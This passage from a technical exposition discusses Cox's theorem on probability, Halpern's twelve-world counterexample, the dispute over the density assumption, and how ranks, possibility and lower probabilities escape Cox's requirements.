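1. Take four events, each inside the one before: U₁, U₂, U₃, U₄. Let x be the value of U₄ given U₃, y that of U₃ given U₂, and z that of U₂ given U₁. The value of U₄ given U₁ is then both (x ⊗ y) ⊗ z and x ⊗ (y ⊗ z), so ⊗ is associative.
2. By a theorem of the mathematician János Aczél, a continuous, strictly increasing and associative ⊗ is ordinary addition on a suitable scale. Exponentials turn addition into multiplication, just as ε^k does for ranks.
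3. With ⊗ now multiplication, let V lie inside U, and let their values be x and y. One can find the value of "U but not V" by starting from U or by starting from ¬V. The two results must agree, so y × neg(x/y) = neg(x) × neg(neg(y)/neg(x)). The solutions are neg(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m) for a positive number m. Raising every value to the power m preserves multiplication and makes neg(x) equal to 1 − x.
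4. If U and V are disjoint, then given "U or V", U is the same as "not V". So Pl(U | U ∪ V) = 1 − Pl(V | U ∪ V). Multiplying by Pl(U ∪ V) gives Pl(U) = Pl(U ∪ V) − Pl(V), which is the sum rule.

The car example illustrates the third step. The probability of at least one fault is 0.109, of no fault 0.891, and of a flat battery 0.01. The probability of a fault without a flat battery is the same whether we start from "at least one fault", which gives 0.109 × (1 − 0.01/0.109) = 0.099, or from a sound battery, which gives 0.99 × (1 − 0.891/0.99) = 0.099.

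Peter Cheeseman, an artificial intelligence researcher, called the theorem the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory", and the physicist E. T. Jaynes based a book on it. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) still presents it as proved, assuming that beliefs are real numbers, that they agree with classical logic when nothing is uncertain, and that different ways of reaching a conclusion give the same value.

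### A counterexample with twelve worlds

The first step establishes associativity only for values x, y and z that occur along one chain of events, but the second step needs it for all values. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 2011; first published in 1999) shows that this gap matters, using an example with twelve worlds in four groups of three. Each world has a weight, and a conditional value is normally a ratio of weights. In each group, ⊗ must combine the value of the first world given the first two with the value of the first two given all three.

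| Group | Weights | What ⊗ must give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 ⊗ 5/11 = 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 ⊗ 11/19 = 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 ⊗ 11/19 = 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 ⊗ 5/19 = 3/19 |

So far this is ordinary probability. Halpern then changes one thing. Whenever the condition contains all of group 4, the weights 3 and 2 in that group become 3 − δ and 2 + δ, where δ is tiny. The first world given the first two keeps the value 3/5, because that condition leaves out the third world. The last line of the table therefore becomes 3/5 ⊗ 5/19 = (3 − δ)/19, and

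(3/5 ⊗ 5/11) ⊗ 11/19 = 3/11 ⊗ 11/19 = 3/19,
3/5 ⊗ (5/11 ⊗ 11/19) = 3/5 ⊗ 5/19 = (3 − δ)/19.

No chain of events in the example has the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in a row, so using the measure never leads to the contradiction. But multiplication remains associative under any rescaling, so no rescaling can turn the measure into a probability. The measure nevertheless meets all of Cox's requirements. Its neg(x) is 1 − x, the values of disjoint events add, and ⊗ can be commutative, strictly increasing above 0 and as smooth as desired.

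The measure never differs from a probability by more than δ. Halpern conjectures that every function meeting Cox's assumptions is similarly close to a rescaled probability, though it is not clear how to define "close". Halpern's theorem about tables also excludes the example, because BN1 requires ⊗ to be associative for all values.

### The dispute over density

The logician Jeff Paris had closed the gap in 1994 with a *density* assumption. It requires that, for any three numbers from 0 to 1, there are chains of four nested events whose successive conditional values come arbitrarily close to those numbers. Associativity holds for the values of each chain, so by continuity it holds for all triples. But no finite set of worlds satisfies the assumption, so it excludes the car's 16 worlds and, as *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) points out, even a single coin toss.

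Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied that the counterexample fails because Cox's 1946 paper explicitly requires associativity for all values. Halpern conceded the point but thought it made the theorem no more persuasive. If ⊗ is associative and smooth, it is multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief, so assuming associativity comes close to assuming the product rule. Halpern added that the equation in the third step must also hold for all values. With both assumptions the theorem covers finite sets of worlds, but the only support for these assumptions is that they hold for the values that occur.

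One way to defend density is to widen the set of events. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, argues that a theory of plausible reasoning should apply to every problem, so its scale should have no gaps. Halpern turns this into a theorem about a family of sets of worlds, all of which may be finite. The same ⊗ and neg apply throughout the family, so the chains that density requires can come from different members. Another version adds imaginary coin tosses to the original worlds, so a person must have beliefs about events that never interested them.

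Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, replace density with the assumption that one can repeat any experiment. If U has the value a, and V has the value b in a separate copy of the experiment, then both together have the value a ⊗ b. This rules out Halpern's measure, because in three copies of the twelve worlds, three events with the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 can occur together, and their joint value would have to be both 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19. The assumption is already a claim about independence, since it uses ⊗ to combine unrelated events.

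None of these repairs allows belief to come in a fixed number of grades, such as "impossible", "surprising" and "normal". Under Terenin and Draper's axioms, each repetition of an event of intermediate value lowers the value further, so no fixed number of grades is enough. Halpern also mentions Nir Friedman's conjecture that Cox's theorem might hold for a single finite set of worlds if conditional values were essentially all different. This condition would remove the coincidences that the twelve-world counterexample depends on, but it would also exclude a fair die, whose six faces have the same probability.

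### Where the alternatives escape

The other frameworks do not depend on this gap, because each violates one of Cox's requirements even when there are infinitely many worlds.

| Framework | Single numerical scale | ⊗ | neg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, product-based possibility | yes | yes | no |
| Min-based possibility | yes | yes, but not strictly increasing | no |
| Lists of probabilities | no | yes | yes |
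| Lower probabilities | yes | no | no |
| Halpern's twelve worlds | yes | yes, but not associative | yes |

The first two steps of the proof work for ranks, because mapping rank k to ε^k turns their ⊗ into multiplication. The negation step fails because it requires the rank of a statement to determine the rank of its negation. The car's owner gives rank 0 to both "the tank is not empty" and "the battery is not flat", but their negations have ranks 1 and 2. Similarly, a statement's possibility of 1 does not determine the possibility of its negation.

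Terenin and Draper defend the negation requirement by arguing that every proposition has exactly one negation. Even so, the value of U need not determine the value of ¬U. For example, a person who gives U rank 0 may believe U or have no opinion about it, but a negation function would assign ¬U the same value in both cases.

One could instead measure belief in U by κ(¬U) − κ(U), which is positive if the person believes U. Negation then changes the sign. But on this measure the owner believes "the tank is not empty" to degree 1, "the battery is not flat" to degree 2, and both together to degree 1. Raising the 2 to 3 would leave the degree for both together at 1, so ⊗ is no longer strictly increasing. In 1990, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gave a similar example, which uses min as ⊗ and neg(x) = 1 − x and cannot be rescaled into a probability.

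In Halpern's framework, the values of U and ¬U always combine to ⊤. A function neg that gives the value of ¬U from the value of U can therefore exist only if, for each a, a single b satisfies a ⊕ b = ⊤. This amounts to cancelling a term from a sum, which no law in the framework allows. Alg4 allows cancellation only in products.

Lists of probabilities have a negation function, which subtracts each entry from 1. But they don't fall on a single scale, because two lists can be incomparable, as the mechanic's ranges for a blown fuse and a flat battery were. Halpern calls the use of real numbers a strong assumption because it makes every two events comparable. Even Jaynes allowed that partially ordered values might be a reasonable alternative.

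A lower probability is again a single number, but neither function exists for lower probabilities. In the example of the two mechanics, u1 and "u2 or w" each have lower probability 0.1, but their opposites have lower probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the lower probability of a statement does not determine that of its opposite.

### How much Halpern's laws demand

Halpern proves that Alg1 to Alg4 are enough for d-separation, and that BN1 to BN8, with the conditions on the tables, are enough for a network to determine one measure. Neither theorem has a converse. The tagged measure for the car violates Alg4 but satisfies all four semi-graphoid rules trivially, because it makes no two variables independent. Friedman and Halpern derive the same rules, for one-sided independence, from the existence of ⊕ and ⊗ and a cancellation condition that min-based possibility violates. They leave open whether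 networks need properties such as commutativity, although these may help with calculation.

Some conditions seem hard to avoid. On the surprise scale with no grade 1, for example, tables can fail to define any measure because the values do not allow division. But nobody has shown that a condition weaker than BN5 would be insufficient.

The laws are also surprisingly easy to satisfy. Friedman and Halpern's conditional extension, mentioned earlier, gives any unconditional plausibility measure a well-behaved ⊗, which is also monotonic and defined for all pairs of values (their Theorem 3.8). This works even for lower probabilities, whose usual conditioning has no ⊗. If the values of disjoint events also determine the value of their union in a monotonic way, the extension has a ⊕ too, and ⊗ distributes over it. They also prove that such a ⊕ exists for a person who has only ranked the worlds.

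The extension achieves this by comparing values only where the laws force a comparison. For example, the owner might consider the value of a flat battery, given that the car has exactly one fault, and the value of an empty tank before any evidence. With ranks, both are 1, the first because 2 − 1 = 1. But ⊕ takes minimums, which depend only on the order of the ranks, so the owner could stretch the scale without disturbing ⊕. If ranks 1 and 2 became 1 and 3, a flat battery given one fault would have rank 2 and be more surprising than an empty tank, which would still have rank 1. If they became 2 and 3, the flat battery would have rank 1 and be less surprising than the empty tank, which would have rank 2. The laws hold either way, so the extension leaves the two values incomparable.

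The same freedom also removes independence. In ranks, the tank is independent of the battery, because both faults together have rank 3, and 3 − 2 = 1. If rank 3 became 4 and the lower ranks stayed the same, an empty tank would have rank 2 given a flat battery but still rank 1 without one. The laws do not require these two values to be equal, so the tank and the battery are dependent in the extension. The semi-graphoid rules still hold and the measure still has a graph, but that graph needs an arrow between the two faults that the owner's network does not have.

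Small tables therefore depend on a scale on which values under different conditions can be equal, and the algebra alone cannot supply one. Probability gets this scale from division, and ranks get it from subtraction. Both operations treat the distances between values as meaningful, but ordering events does not specify those distances.
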